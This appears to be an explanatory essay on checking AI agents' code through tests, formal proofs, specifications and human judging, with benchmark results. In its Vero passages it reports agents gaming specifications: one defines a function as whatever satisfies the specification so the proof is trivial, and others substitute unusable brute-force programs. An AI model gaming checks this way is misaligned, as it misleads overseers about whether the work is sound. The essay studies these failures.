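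The second agent used about 126,000 tokens per program on its tests, which wrongly blocked more than half of the correct programs. Fewer than 1% of the tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. With 70 tests and a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong test is about 50%. At first, the tests blocked 14 of 15 correct programs, because the researchers' software marked tests it couldn't run as failures.

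Because the second agent wrote its tests before seeing the code, it also noticed points that the specification left open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The builder never raised any of these, and neither agent asked whether an administrator may read other people's documents. Sion and April conclude that verification can't ensure that the specification describes what people want, or that the real environment matches what the specification's authors assumed.

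### Proof

Formal verification replaces a list of test inputs with a specification, a precise statement about what a program does on every input. Someone then writes a proof of the statement, and another program checks each step. For a function that sorts a list, a first attempt at a specification might say only that the output is in order. Here it is in simplified notation, followed by a better one:

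```text
Version 1:  for every list xs,
            sort(xs) is in order

Version 2:  for every list xs,
            sort(xs) is in order, and
            sort(xs) contains the same items as xs
```

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies version 1, because an empty list counts as sorted. Version 2 rules this out by requiring "the same items", which has to include how often each item appears. Otherwise, the function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass.

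A function can sort a list by starting with an empty list and inserting the items one at a time, each in its proper place. To prove that it works, we need to show that an empty list is in order, and that inserting an item in its proper place keeps a list in order and adds exactly that item. Together, these two facts cover lists of every length, which no number of tests could do.

A model can write the proof, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker is a small piece of code with versions in several programming languages. A bug in one version is therefore unlikely to be in another.

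But version 2 is still only a partial win condition. A function could try every possible order of the items until it finds a sorted one. It would satisfy the specification, but with 20 items and a billion attempts per second, it could take 77 years.

#### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, has now proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

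These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the tests into specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library. The proofs show, for example, that no input up to a set size can crash the test program with a memory error. Claude also found and fixed bugs that testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

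This answers one of the security problems, since ordinary tests are poor at ruling out memory errors. The guarantees apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a model of Linux. They also cover only the properties that someone specified. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it could satisfy the specification just as the empty list satisfies version 1.

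#### Errors in the specifications

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can write whole programs and prove them correct. They translated 43 software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects, at an average cost of $106 per completed project. The agents had 90 minutes per project, and newer models can probably complete more.

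Some specifications contained mistakes. Vero lets an agent submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the reference program violates it. While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues found and repaired 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the projects this way. One project decodes Base64, a way of writing data as text that uses an equals sign to fill unused space at the end. One specification required the decoder to recognise the equals sign as filler, while another listed it among the characters to reject. No program could do both, but manual reviewers had missed the error.

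This method can't find a specification that is too weak. For example, a correct sorting function satisfies the specification "the output is in order", so the method would not flag it. An agent could then prove that its code meets the specification without anyone noticing that the output isn't required to contain the same items as the input. As with benchmark tests, mistakes that let bad work pass are harder to notice than mistakes that reject good work.

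Agents also exploited gaps in the specifications. One project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference program uses a fast but complicated method. Three of the four agents replaced it with a short program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that their version meets all 19 specifications. When they had to use the reference program, they proved only 12. The short program is correct, but Ye and colleagues say it would be unusable in practice.

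In another case, the proof was valid but concerned the wrong program. The task was to find the route through a network with the lowest total weight. An agent defined the function as "whatever answer satisfies the specification", which made the proof trivial, and attached an ordinary program to run instead. This program gave correct results on 20,440 test networks, but the agent had proved nothing about it. Vero's grader now rejects this trick.

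With a proof, the open question is therefore whether the specification is complete, rather than whether the code meets it. This is often a big improvement, because a specification can be much shorter than the program, and people can read it. But someone still has to notice if it leaves out a requirement such as speed.

### People judging the finished work

Written criteria, like those in SWE Atlas, can cover qualities that are hard to test or prove. But a language model usually has to apply them, and its verdicts can be unstable. Zhang and colleagues gave the official judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, the same answers twice, and its verdicts differed on 72 of 500 tasks.

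The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, relies on human judgment instead. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture and video animation. People judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where it is.

The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is strong evidence that agents have become much better at whole pieces of work, because the score doesn't depend on a list of requirements that an agent could satisfy while doing the job badly.

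The judges don't need to foresee every possible fault, because they can recognise one when they see it. They can still miss a security hole or badly organised code in a product that looks fine. They also see only what the agent delivered, not how it behaved while working. The professional's version may also have faults. Above all, people have to inspect every result, which is too slow for training.

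### Would enough layers do?

One could combine all these methods and hope that each catches what the others miss. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is optimistic about proof in particular. If an AI can prove that its code is correct, Kleppmann would prefer that code to handwritten code and wouldn't want people to review it. The cost of proof is falling. Inc. Russia describes an AI tool that verified the messaging protocol of the app Signal in half a day for less than $500, a job that had taken three specialists five months.

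One reason to layer checks is that together they miss fewer wrong patches. If three checks each miss 20% of wrong patches, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three together miss only 0.8%. But checks often share mistakes. If 10 of every 100 wrong patches break only a requirement that nobody wrote down, all three checks will pass those 10, and so will a fourth check based on the same specification. Adding checks also rejects more correct patches. If each check rejects 5% of them, and those mistakes are unrelated, three checks reject about 14%.

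Sceptics expect the unwritten requirements to remain a problem. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped verify seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft, warn in the Inc. Russia article that specifications written by AI may give developers a false sense of security. Will Wilson, who runs Antithesis, says in the same article that the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

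An optimist can reply that an unwritten requirement can be written down once someone breaks it. Sion and April propose adding requirements whenever a program fails in real use, which should work well for lasting rules. For example, after an agent proposed a second place to store GitButler users' names and email addresses, the maintainer could have written a rule against it for later agents to follow.

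Adding checks works less well when the decision to accept a change depends on a project's plans. One maintainer turned down a faster way of loading a file because it postponed work that every session would need anyway. Whether a new feature is worth maintaining is even harder to check, because the answer can change with the project's priorities, and maintainers may not know it until they see the proposal. A written rule can record their decision afterwards, but it may not settle the next one.

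A project could test who is right by turning every reason for rejecting an agent's work into a written rule, then counting how often reviewers still find new reasons. If new reasons became rare, people could safely review much less. The second version of FrontierCode has 43% more blockers than the first, which suggests that the maintainers hadn't run out of requirements, but this is weak evidence because its tasks are also larger.
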